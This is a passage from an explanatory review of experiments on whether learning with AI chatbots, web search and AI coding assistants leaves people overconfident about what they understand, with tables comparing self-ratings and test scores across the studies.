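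Students scored almost half a standard deviation higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was slightly more than half a standard deviation lower. The researchers suggest that students took the smooth lecture as a sign that they were learning and the effort of the active class as a sign that they were failing to. Students were also less used to the active format and may have found its interruptions frustrating, which could have contributed to the lower ratings. As with Roediger and Karpicke's comparison of rereading and testing, the ratings don't show how well students could tell which parts of the material they had understood.

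### Mistaking outside help for one's own ability

The students in these experiments knew that the instructor had done the explaining, but they misjudged how much they had learned. A person who gets help with a task can make a different mistake. She may be right that she solved a problem and found it easy, but wrong to think she could have solved it alone. She can misjudge the source of her success in this way whether or not the help taught her something.

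Such mistakes are likely because people notice their feelings more readily than the sources of those feelings (Schwarz, 2018). The fourth experiment by Hertwig and colleagues shows this on a small scale. Fifty students counted the syllables in city names, which made the names easier to recognize later. When they then judged which of two cities was larger, 55 percent of their choices were the city whose syllables they had counted. Students who were worse at remembering which names they had worked on seemed to be more affected, though the evidence was weak. The others may have discounted the ease because they remembered its source.

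*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on internet search. In a typical experiment, some participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to questions on unrelated topics. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searching was unlikely to have taught them about those topics. This happened even when their searches had failed to find an answer.

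The comparison has at least three other possible explanations.

- **The people who did not search may have lost confidence.** As Wilson and Meyers found, people who fail to explain one device also doubt their knowledge of others. This is less of a concern in the experiments where the comparison group read the same explanations instead of having to produce their own.
- **People may have rated what they could explain with the internet's help.** To check this, the researchers asked participants to choose a brain image that showed how active their own brain would be when they answered. People who had searched chose more active brains, which suggests that they were thinking of knowledge in their heads.
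- **Search results may make an explanation feel familiar before people read it.** Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability*, repeated the basic finding. They then showed some participants a list of results with short previews, without letting them search. These people became as confident as those who had searched.

The experiment with previews suggests that people can become overconfident without doing the searching themselves. A glimpse of the answer may be enough to make the full explanation feel like something they already knew. If so, the two kinds of mistake are harder to separate, because ease of reading would be one reason people take outside information for their own knowledge.

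Adrian Ward found a similar effect with factual questions in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021), which reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. People who answered general-knowledge questions with Google became more confident in their own memory and thinking, and expected to do better on a future test without the internet. Ward suggests that a fast search may return the answer before people can discover that they don't know it.

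Searching for information online can also reduce how much people learn. *Information Without Knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2022) compared people who prepared for a quiz by searching online with people who were given the same information directly. Across five experiments, those who searched did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

Hints raise the same problem in a simpler form, because the person still produces the answer herself. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) found that people who had received help with a task overestimated how well they would do without it. To predict her unaided performance, a person who has had a hint must imagine how long she would have been stuck and whether she would have found the answer, because the hint kept her from experiencing the task without help.

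Some hints are also hard to recognize as help. In *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning*, Dantlgraber, Kuhlmann and Reips (2019) gave 403 people four puzzles about how a pattern of symbols would change. In some puzzles the symbols moved across a grid, and in others they filled gaps in a pattern. For half of the participants, the symbols suggested the rule, with human figures that walked and crosses that joined up. For the rest, the researchers swapped the symbols. People with the suggestive symbols solved an average of 2.33 puzzles, compared with 1.87 for the others. The two groups took about the same time and did not differ in how long they thought they had taken. The researchers did not ask people to rate their ability, but a solver who judged it by her score or speed would have had little reason to credit the symbols.

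Someone who predicts too high a score after getting hints may have mistaken some of the help for her own ability, or she may have noticed the help and expected to learn more from it than she did. To tell these apart, an experimenter could ask her how well she would have done on the original problems without the hints, and how well she will do on new ones. If she overestimates only her future score, she has probably misjudged how much the hints taught her. If she also overestimates how she would have done alone, she has mistaken some of the help for her own ability.

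## Do AI explanations make people think they understand more than they do?

The student with the vaccine book could have asked a chatbot to explain vaccines instead. She would have had a clear answer within seconds, without choosing between several web pages or working out how they fit together. To find out whether this would leave her overconfident, an experimenter would have to measure both how much she thinks she understands and how much she actually does. Several experiments on AI explanations measured only one.

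### Easier research, fewer reasons

For *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 students at a German university in the spring of 2023 to advise a fictitious friend who feared that sunscreen with mineral nanoparticles might harm his health. The students had 20 minutes to research the question, 44 with an early version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and 47 with Google. They then rated how demanding the research had been and wrote a recommendation without notes. The researchers counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, such as the danger of inhaling nanoparticles from a spray.

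| | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Load from the complexity of the material (1–7) | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Load from the presentation of the information (1–7) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Load from connecting and making sense of it (1–7) | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Relevant points in the recommendation (of 7) | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Students who used ChatGPT found the research easier than students who used Google, but they gave fewer reasons for their advice. The two groups had similar knowledge of nanotechnology. Stadler and colleagues suggest that the effort of connecting ideas leads to deeper learning, and that ChatGPT spared students this effort. In their data, the difference in this effort statistically accounted for the difference in the number of reasons. But they measured effort with a questionnaire and did not vary it independently, so the Google group may have reported more effort because they had found more ideas to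 connect.

In this experiment, students who rated the research as more demanding tended to mention more relevant points, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.38, partly because the Google group was higher on both. A ChatGPT user who assumed she had done well because the research felt easy would have been mistaken. But the experiment didn't measure how much students thought they had learned, so it can't show whether ChatGPT users made that assumption.

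### The same text, through a chatbot or on a screen

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, measured students' confidence too. They adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure for exposing the illusion of explanatory depth. The 102 participants, all university students, had to answer four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. The researchers had used ChatGPT-4.5 to generate a detailed explanation for each question in advance, and they randomly divided the students into three groups:

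- The *chatbot group* put the questions to a customized version of ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations.
- The *reading group* saw the same explanations on a screen, without knowing where they came from.
- The *control group* got no explanations.

Students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how good an explanation they could give, and rated their explanations after writing them. Ratings fell, as they usually do in such experiments, and fell most in the chatbot group. The drop was 0.54 points larger than in the reading group (standard error 0.25, p = 0.030) and 0.90 points larger than in the control group (standard error 0.25, p < 0.001). The comparison with the reading group is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 1.03 points, so the true difference could be tiny or about twice the estimate.

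The chatbot group also wrote worse explanations than the reading group. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a later paper on the experiment, reports that both human coders and automatic text measures rated the chatbot group's explanations as less accurate. According to *Estudiar usando ChatGPT genera una falsa sensación de conocimiento*, a 2026 report in the Argentine newspaper El Día, two graders gave the chatbot group an average of 2.47 out of 4 and the reading group 2.75. The chatbot group's answers were shorter, averaging 43.8 words against 59.6, and used a less varied vocabulary. The reading group also stayed closer to the wording of the original text, but that may show only that they remembered more phrases, so the graders' scores are better evidence of understanding.

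Ratings could drop more in the chatbot group even if the chatbot didn't raise students' confidence. Suppose students in both groups first rate themselves at 5. The reading group then writes explanations that they rate at 4.5, while the chatbot group writes poorer ones that they rate at 4. In this case, the chatbot group started out no more confident but had learned less, and didn't realize it until they tried to explain. El Día describes the chatbot group as more confident too, in which case the chatbot would have affected both confidence and learning. Either way, writing the explanation seems to have worked as a warning, because the students with weaker explanations lowered their ratings more.

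### What could explain the difference?

Both groups received identical text, so its fluency cannot explain the difference between them, though it may have made both overconfident. By subtraction, ratings fell about 0.36 points more in the reading group than in the control group, but the standard errors are large enough that this difference could be due to chance.

Asking the question may itself have made students feel more knowledgeable. A student who types a question and immediately gets the answer may feel that she has worked something out, as people may after an internet search. But in Eliseev and Marsh's experiment, previews of search results raised people's confidence just as much as searching did, so people may not need to ask anything to get this effect.

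The students in the chatbot group also knew that the explanations came from ChatGPT, so they may have trusted the text more and checked their understanding of it less. Or they may have felt that they could always ask again. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* notes that people may mistake such access to knowledge for their own knowledge. Students who think they can ask again also have less reason to remember the answer, which might explain why the chatbot group wrote shorter and weaker explanations.

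Alternatively, the chatbot group may simply have read less carefully. Typing questions and waiting for replies may have distracted them, or they may have been used to skimming text in a chat window. This would explain their poorer answers without any special effect of AI on confidence.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the chatbot group both asked questions and knew the source, while the reading group did neither. A follow-up could tell half of the reading group that ChatGPT had written the text. If their ratings then fell as much as the chatbot group's, knowing the source would be enough to produce the effect. If telling them made no difference, asking questions or the chat format would be a more likely cause.

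### An experiment that found little illusion

In *Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, presented at the information systems conference AMCIS, Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues (2026) found at most a weak illusion of understanding. In their experiment, mechanical engineering and computer science students learned how wind turbines work from an 18-page PDF, a conversation with a generative AI system, or such a conversation after a short self-explanation task. They then judged their learning and took tests of memory and *transfer*, the ability to apply what one has learned to new problems.

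The researchers defined the *illusion of knowledge* as the difference between a student's judgment and her test score, which is the usual measure of bias. This measure is better than a drop in self-ratings because it compares confidence directly with performance. The researchers found only a statistically nonsignificant trend in the illusion for memory and no effect for transfer.

This result doesn't directly contradict the one from Chile. Aslanov and Felmer kept the text the same and changed how students received it, whereas an 18-page PDF and a conversation differ in length, order and probably content. If the PDF also left students overconfident, comparing it with the conversation would show little difference. Engineering students may also have known enough about machines to notice when they didn't follow an explanation.

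Students who did the self-explanation task before using AI did worse on the transfer test than students who used only the AI or only the PDF. This was the clearest result, and the researchers had not expected it. The harm was greatest among students who knew little about the topic, and Lepennetier and colleagues conclude that self-explanation may hinder learning when people have little prior knowledge. One reason could be that beginners who have to explain a wind turbine before learning about it can only guess, and their guesses may then affect what they ask the AI or how they interpret its answers.

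Their paper's title describes this as an interaction between AI and self-explanation, but no group did the self-explanation task before reading the PDF. The task might have been just as harmful there, in which case the problem would have nothing to do with AI. Timing may also matter. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede's participants explained a text to themselves as they read it, and Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's students did their task after watching the video, so both had something to explain.

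### When learners notice that they have learned less

People who learn less from a chatbot sometimes seem to realize that they have learned less. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven experiments that Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran with more than 10,000 participants. In most of them, people researched a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, either with a chatbot like ChatGPT or by following links from a Google search. They could take as long as they liked, and then they wrote advice on the topic to a friend.

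People who used a chatbot felt they had learned less. They put less effort into the advice they wrote, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. Other participants, who did not know which tool the writers had used, found this advice less informative and helpful and were less likely to adopt it.

Web search might have had an advantage only because it exposed people to more varied information. To test this, Melumad and Yun ran an experiment in which 1,979 people could each enter only one query. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) explains that everyone then saw the same prepared information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some people saw its AI-generated overview and others saw ordinary search results. The advantage for web links remained in both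 experiments.

Adding links to a chatbot's answers did not remove the difference either. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, about 800 people took part in an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on any of the links. People who already feel they have their answer have little reason to use a link to check their understanding.

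The experiments by Aslanov and Felmer and by Melumad and Yun suggest different answers about whether people notice. In the first, students did not anticipate how poor their explanations would be. In the second, chatbot users reported learning less than people who searched, and they had in fact learned less. But Melumad and Yun compared the average reports of the two groups, which doesn't show that either group judged its learning accurately. Chatbot users might report learning three quarters as much as people who searched when they had learned only half as much. They would still be overestimating their learning, even though they reported learning less.

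They may also have judged their learning by how little effort they made. Hedrih reports that people spent less time learning from AI summaries and said they had learned fewer new things. If they took a short, easy session as a sign that they had not learned much, they made the opposite inference from students in the Harvard physics course, who seem to have taken effort as a sign that they were *not* learning. The two groups may have differed because the effort was of different kinds. Reading several web pages takes time, but each page offers something new, while a student who gets stuck on a physics problem experiences failure. If so, whether AI makes people overconfident may depend partly on the kind of work it replaces.

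Written advice is also an indirect measure of what people know, because someone can know a lot about vegetable gardens and not bother to write it down. Hedrih notes that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so people who felt less involved had little reason to make an effort. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the psychologists who proposed the alarm hypothesis, told Science News Explores that the results show that chatbots reduce people's motivation to think for themselves. He added that people could get some of the benefits of a web search by following a chatbot's links or checking its facts.

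In Fisher, Smiley and Grillo's experiments, people who searched online did worse on a quiz than people who got the information directly. A quiz tests memory for particular facts, which searchers may never have found or may have skimmed past. Giving good advice also requires selecting and combining facts, which people do more when they have to put together information from several pages.

### Why "I understand" is not enough

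In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel asked 128 people to rate how well they understood a machine-learning model, but did not test their understanding. Each person saw seven charts or images meant to reveal how the model reaches its predictions, such as a picture of a circuit board with the area flagged as suspicious marked in yellow. They saw each one both with and without an explanation from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. With the explanations, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

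Such ratings can rise by the same amount whether people's understanding improves, stays the same or gets worse. In the invented example below, a reader first expects to answer 60 percent of questions about a chart correctly. After seeing the explanation, she expects to answer 70 percent correctly. She would have scored 50 percent without it.

| Effect of the explanation | Expected score afterwards | Actual score afterwards | Overconfidence (10 points before) |
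|---|---|---|---|
| It teaches her a lot | 70% | 75% | −5 |
| It teaches her nothing | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| It misleads her | 70% | 40% | +30 |

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding explanation could either create an illusion of understanding or help people understand the visualisation. People who had rarely used such tools before gained the most, but this doesn't settle the question, because they may have had the most to learn or may have been the least able to notice what they had missed.

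The explanation of the circuit board shows how people could feel they understood more than they did. Readers correctly learned from it that the yellow area marks where the model detected something unusual, not why the fault occurred or what kind it was. A reader could follow this and still not know how the model works, which was the subject of the question. The explanation also included a result from an earlier study, in which such images raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. This result is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone understand it. For high-stakes uses, the researchers recommend checking people's comprehension and testing whether they can detect errors.

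Favorable ratings from someone other than the learner can also fail to predict learning. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach people an efficient way to find faults. Each problem showed an electrical circuit with one faulty component, and people had to choose the first test to run. The best test divides the possible locations of the fault as evenly as possible. If p is the fraction of locations in the smaller group, the information a test provides, in bits, is

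H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, and a test that separates one location from the other seven provides about 0.54 bits. People's scores depended on how much information their chosen test provided, so the researchers could measure whether they had learned the strategy without asking how well they understood it.

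The researchers used several language models to write explanations of the strategy and three AI models to rate such explanations. The AI explanations were rated higher than ones from hand-written templates, even though templates like these had successfully taught people in earlier studies. The researchers then tested the AI explanations on people. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned only from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read AI explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead.

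The AI explanations gave people no detectable advantage on circuits or on two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those with expert explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than either of the other groups. That result comes from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so it needs to be replicated. Ai and colleagues think that the AI explanations were too long and complex for the task, and that the AI judges did not mark them down for this. Newer models may write better explanations. Participants did not rate their own understanding, so the experiment shows that a highly rated explanation can fail to teach, but not that it made learners think they understood more than they did.

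A rise in perceived understanding can also partly reflect a real gain. In Roark, Choi and colleagues' *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* (2026), 44 medical students prepared for one case discussion with a chatbot designed to ask them to explain and justify their reasoning, and for another with lecture notes, textbooks and other usual resources.

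| Measure | Chatbot | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding after preparing (1–5) | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Quiz 2–4 days after the discussion (of 2) | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Exam questions at the end of the course block (of 2) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Teachers' grade for written preparation (of 12) | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Teachers' grade for the discussion (of 16) | 14.9 | 13.7 |

The quiz is weak evidence that the chatbot gave students only a feeling of understanding. It had two questions, and most students answered both correctly, which left almost no room for improvement. Students also took it after the discussion, which had given everyone another chance to learn the material. The teachers, who did not know how each student had prepared, gave reliably higher grades when students had prepared with the chatbot.

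These grades are also an imperfect measure of understanding. The discussion grade included communication and professionalism, and only one teacher graded each performance. The chatbot also guided students through the case in the same order as the form they had to fill in, so some of the improvement in their written preparation may have come from help with the form rather than a better understanding of the disease.

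## Do people who practise with AI notice when they have not learned?

Practice builds skill and gives learners evidence of how much they have. A student who solves three out of ten problems on her own has good reason to expect a low mark. If she solves seven with a chatbot's help, she has to work out how many of them she could solve alone.

Some researchers who study practice with AI test people without help but never ask them what they think they have learned.

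### A chatbot in math class

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did both with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. (The final version of their paper came out in 2025.) The students, in grades 9 to 11, had four 90-minute math sessions in the fall of 2023, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes how each session went:

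1. A teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board.
2. Students worked on practice problems. All of them could use their notes and textbook. The control classes had nothing else, while the other classes also had laptops with one of two chat programs, both running GPT-4. *GPT Base* worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. *GPT Tutor* gave hints and avoided giving away the full solution.
3. Students took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

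Practice and exam scores both counted toward students' grades.

For every problem, GPT Tutor's instructions included the solution and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written. In one problem, students had to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student had made no progress, GPT Tutor was supposed to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. GPT Base's instructions contained only the problem and a request to help the student solve it.

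| | Notes and textbook only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Unaided exam score | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| Students' beliefs, compared with the control group's | – | Had not done worse or learned less | Had done better on the exam |

The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each program. Compared with the control group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. On the exam, students who had practiced with GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the control group, or about 5 points out of 100. Students who had practiced with GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group.

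Students who practised with GPT Base learned less than the control group and did not realize it. Those who practised with GPT Tutor learned about as much as the control group but thought they had done better.

Their practice scores may have misled them. If students had expected to do as well on the exam as in practice, those in the control group would have been roughly right, on average, while those with GPT Tutor would have overestimated their exam scores by about 33 points.

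The Hechinger Report takes the survey answers as a sign that ChatGPT makes students overconfident. That is a reasonable conclusion about GPT Tutor, because those students had just taken the exam and still thought they had done better than they had. It is less clear what the students with GPT Base failed to notice. The exam was difficult for everyone, and a student who couldn't solve most of it could easily have noticed that she was struggling. But to notice that the chatbot had harmed her learning, she would have had to know that she would have scored about five points higher without it, and nothing in the session showed her that.

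### Copied answers

GPT Base might have harmed learning by teaching students mistakes. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT-4 answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. Most of its errors were in the reasoning and the rest in the arithmetic.

Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that the AI's faulty reasoning on a practice problem lowered students' scores on the matching exam problem. The AI's arithmetic and reasoning mistakes lowered practice scores by similar amounts, although the researchers had expected students to catch arithmetic mistakes more easily because they know arithmetic fairly well. Students seem to have copied the answers without following the steps.

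Copying would also explain why students did not notice what they were missing. A student who immediately asks for the answer never reaches the step where she would have got stuck. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, and more of them proposed their own answers or asked for help with a particular step.

### Predicting an unaided score

In Ballotti's (2026) dissertation at East Texas A&M University, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, students watched a statistics lecture and then worked on practice problems with AI available from the start, with AI available only after a delay, or without AI. Before a test, they predicted how well they would do on it without outside help.

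Students who had AI from the start predicted lower scores than students who practiced without it. AI also harmed their performance on the test, so as a group they were right to expect less. Ballotti did not find the overconfidence that Fisher and Oppenheimer had found among people who received hints. (His abstract also mentions small positive effects of AI-assisted practice on both predictions and learning, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that AI did harm.)

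The students may have predicted lower scores because they noticed particular things they couldn't do. Or they may have believed that people learn less when AI helps them, and the words "without external assistance" may have reminded them of this. That general belief could improve a student's calibration, but it would not help her decide whether to review standard deviations or confidence intervals. Lower predictions can still be too high.

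The kind of help may also matter. When people judge how much they have learned, they can easily overlook a small hint, but they are less likely to overlook a chatbot that wrote out the whole solution. If so, more obvious help could harm learning more but distort these judgments less.

Students who had to wait for the AI did not predict reliably lower scores than students who had no AI. The delay gave them time to struggle with the problems first, but it did not significantly improve their learning.

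### Fewer errors, less learning

When a programmer makes a mistake, her program often stops and displays an error message. Unlike the difficulty of reading pale print, an error message usually indicates a specific problem, and it often identifies the line. AI assistance can prevent many of these errors.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week, most of them professional or freelance developers. None had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

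The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group was not reliably faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without any errors, ten had AI. Some errors were just misspelled names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a function that waits for something, such as a timer, runs only if the programmer writes "await" in front of it. If she leaves it out, Python shows a warning that the function never ran. Developers without AI ran into more errors of this kind, and the quiz tested the ideas behind them. The gap between the groups' quiz scores was largest on questions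 about finding faults in code.

Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors helped people learn. The experiment can't establish this, because the groups differed in other ways too. For instance, people without AI spent more time actively writing code. What people did with their errors also seems to have mattered. The four people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code averaged 24 percent on the quiz, the lowest of any group. The seven who asked the AI only about concepts and fixed their many errors themselves averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

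Developers who had used AI reported learning less than those who had not. Some wrote that they had been "lazy" or that there were "still a lot of gaps" in their understanding. But they gave these answers after the quiz, which may have revealed the gaps, so the answers don't show that they would have noticed before taking it.

The developers' difficulty ratings are less encouraging. Those with AI found the Trio tasks easier, but the two groups found the quiz about equally hard, even though the AI group scored 17 points lower. If how hard the quiz felt closely matched what people didn't know, the AI group should have found it harder.

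Developers and statistics students who used AI thought they had learned less, but the Turkish students who used GPT Base did not. The developers may have been better judges because they were experienced adults who had learned libraries without help. The harm to their learning was also larger, at 17 points on the quiz compared with about 5 on the math exam, so it may have been easier to notice. And students in 2026 had probably heard more warnings about AI and learning than students in 2023. No study has compared these explanations.

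### Knowing whose work it is

If people mistook an AI system's work for their own, they might also overestimate what they could do without the system. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) asked students how much of their work was their own. The participants were computer science undergraduates at the University of New South Wales, most with little programming experience. They had 30 minutes to write three short C functions, using either ChatGPT-4.5 or a version of Google search without AI features. They then answered ten questions about the programs without looking at their code, and answered the same questions two days later.

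| | ChatGPT (29 students) | Google (26 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall questions, same day | 41% | 53% |
| Recall questions, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Could accurately recall a line of their code, same day | 48% | 85% |
| Average share of the code they called their own | 45% | 81% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Beliefs about their learning | Not measured | Not measured |

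Students who used ChatGPT claimed, on average, less than half of the code as their own, and 38 percent named ChatGPT as the main author or a coauthor. Their claims may have been fairly accurate, because 15 of the 29 students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted ChatGPT's solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it.

A student might know that ChatGPT wrote a function and still overestimate how well she understands it, expecting to be able to explain it tomorrow because she followed every line. Bergh and Vassar warn that good marks can give students an "illusion of learning", but they did not ask students how much they had learned or expected to remember, so their results don't show whether the students with ChatGPT had this illusion.

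The students also rated each task for difficulty and mental effort on nine-point scales. Both groups rated the effort of the first task at about 2.9. By the third, the rating had risen to about 5.2 in the Google group and about 4.0 in the ChatGPT group. But the groups did not differ reliably in how much harder they found the later tasks. Bergh and Vassar suggest that ChatGPT users knew the problems were getting harder but left the extra work to ChatGPT. If so, they noticed the warning and responded by getting help, which is a sensible way to finish a task but does little to teach someone how to do it. However, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference in felt difficulty.

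The lower recall scores also have a less worrying explanation. Some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, and people remember a solution better when they wrote it themselves. The Google group also spent about eight minutes longer on the tasks. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier experiment in which AI helped beginners write better Python code and had no significant effect on how much they retained, either immediately or a week later.

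### Giving up without AI

A person can also respond to difficulty by giving up. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In each, some people solved problems with an assistant based on GPT-5 and others solved them alone. The assistant had each problem and its solution, so people using it could get the correct answer by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems without help.

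People could skip any problem, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the others, give the share of problems people solved among those they did not skip.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) | Solved if not skipped, AI | Solved if not skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | 71% | 82% |
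| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% | 83% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% | 90% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. Skipping accounts for only part of this, because they also did worse on the problems they tried.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group, while weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment avoided this bias by using a pretest without AI. The difference between the groups in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

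Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign that people had lost the motivation to persist, but people may also skip a problem because they have correctly judged that they can't solve it. To distinguish these two reasons, the study would have needed to ask people how confident they were before they skipped. The researchers also report no measure of what people thought they had learned, so the experiments can't show whether people noticed the harm.

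Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might persist less after using AI. One is that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. The other is that they get used to quick answers, so ordinary work starts to feel unusually hard. The second idea fits the view that people notice changes in how easy something feels more than how easy it feels overall. It would mean that AI can cause false alarms as well as misses. For example, a fraction problem might feel hopeless only because the last twelve took a few seconds each with AI. The experiments did not measure how hard the problems felt, so neither explanation has direct evidence.

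In the second experiment, 61 percent of people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group's 77. Some of the difference between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints may have existed before the experiment, so these scores don't establish that asking for hints is harmless. The 37 people who had AI but said they did not use it solved 89 percent, although they had worked without help, just like the control group. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. The pretest showed no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

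Knowing that AI help is harmful may not make people use less of it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and her coauthors ran a three-month study in chess clubs. Players who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30 percent, while those who received help only at times set by the system improved by 64 percent. Bastani compares an AI tutor to a jar of cookies in the kitchen. People may know that cookies aren't good for them and still find it hard to stop at one.

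### Heavy users who feel they have learned more

Researchers at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea randomly assigned 88 university students to use GPT-4o at different stages of studying high-school material, according to Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*. Students who used it while solving problems did better on a later test than students who used it only while reading about the concepts. Within the problem-solving group, however, students who usually relied heavily on AI tended to score lower but reported more learning and more satisfaction.

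Illingworth (2026), in *You Did Not Learn That With AI*, concludes from this study that the false confidence comes "from the tool". But the researchers assigned only the stage at which students used AI, not how heavily they relied on it. Weaker students may rely on AI more because they need more help, and they would probably have scored lower without it too. Weaker learners also tend to overestimate themselves even without AI, as Hu and colleagues found. So heavy users could have lower scores and higher confidence even if AI affected neither.

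Researchers could test whether reliance itself causes overconfidence by randomly assigning students different limits on how many answers they may request, then comparing their predicted and actual scores on an unaided test.

### Would newer models change the results?

The models in these studies are all old by the standards of late 2026. The Turkish students used GPT-4, the developers and the Korean students used GPT-4o, the UNSW students used ChatGPT-4.5, and the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments used GPT-5. The tools have changed so quickly that Bergh and Vassar, whose students worked with ChatGPT-4.5, built their statistical analysis with Claude Code, a coding agent running the much newer model Fable 5.1.

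More accurate answers would probably not have prevented the harm. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the correct solutions, and Shen and Tamkin's assistant could write correct code for both tasks, yet people who used them still did worse afterwards. In the Turkish experiment, copying seems to have done more harm than GPT-4's mistakes. A chatbot that was always right would have raised practice scores further and made them an even worse predictor of exam scores. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable difference between ChatGPT versions in their effect on learning, but it included no models newer than the GPT-4 generation.

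The form of the help seems to matter more. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received math help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, while those who received none improved by about 2 percent. Access to AI also raised learning in an experiment at Middlebury College. GPT Tutor did not improve exam scores, but Alp Sungu, one of its designers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that the team tested only one tool with fairly simple instructions.

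Coding agents can do much more of the work than the chat assistants in these experiments. Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more, since a person using one has less need to read the code or even to work out what to ask. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had used such agents. The median student had read 30 percent of the generated code before committing it (saving it to the project). Only 27 percent agreed that the code was truly theirs, which suggests that most, like the UNSW students, did not mistake the AI's work for their own. About half (17) felt responsible for the code's defects, but six of them could not modify it without the agent.

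## Can people tell that they do not know once AI has supplied an answer?

Suppose the friend who asked about vaccines also wants to know how long a tetanus shot lasts. The student has no idea, and without her phone she would say so. With a chatbot, she can read out "about ten years" a few seconds later and feel sure of it. She only has to judge whether this answer is right, whereas a student who practises with AI has to predict how she will do later without help.

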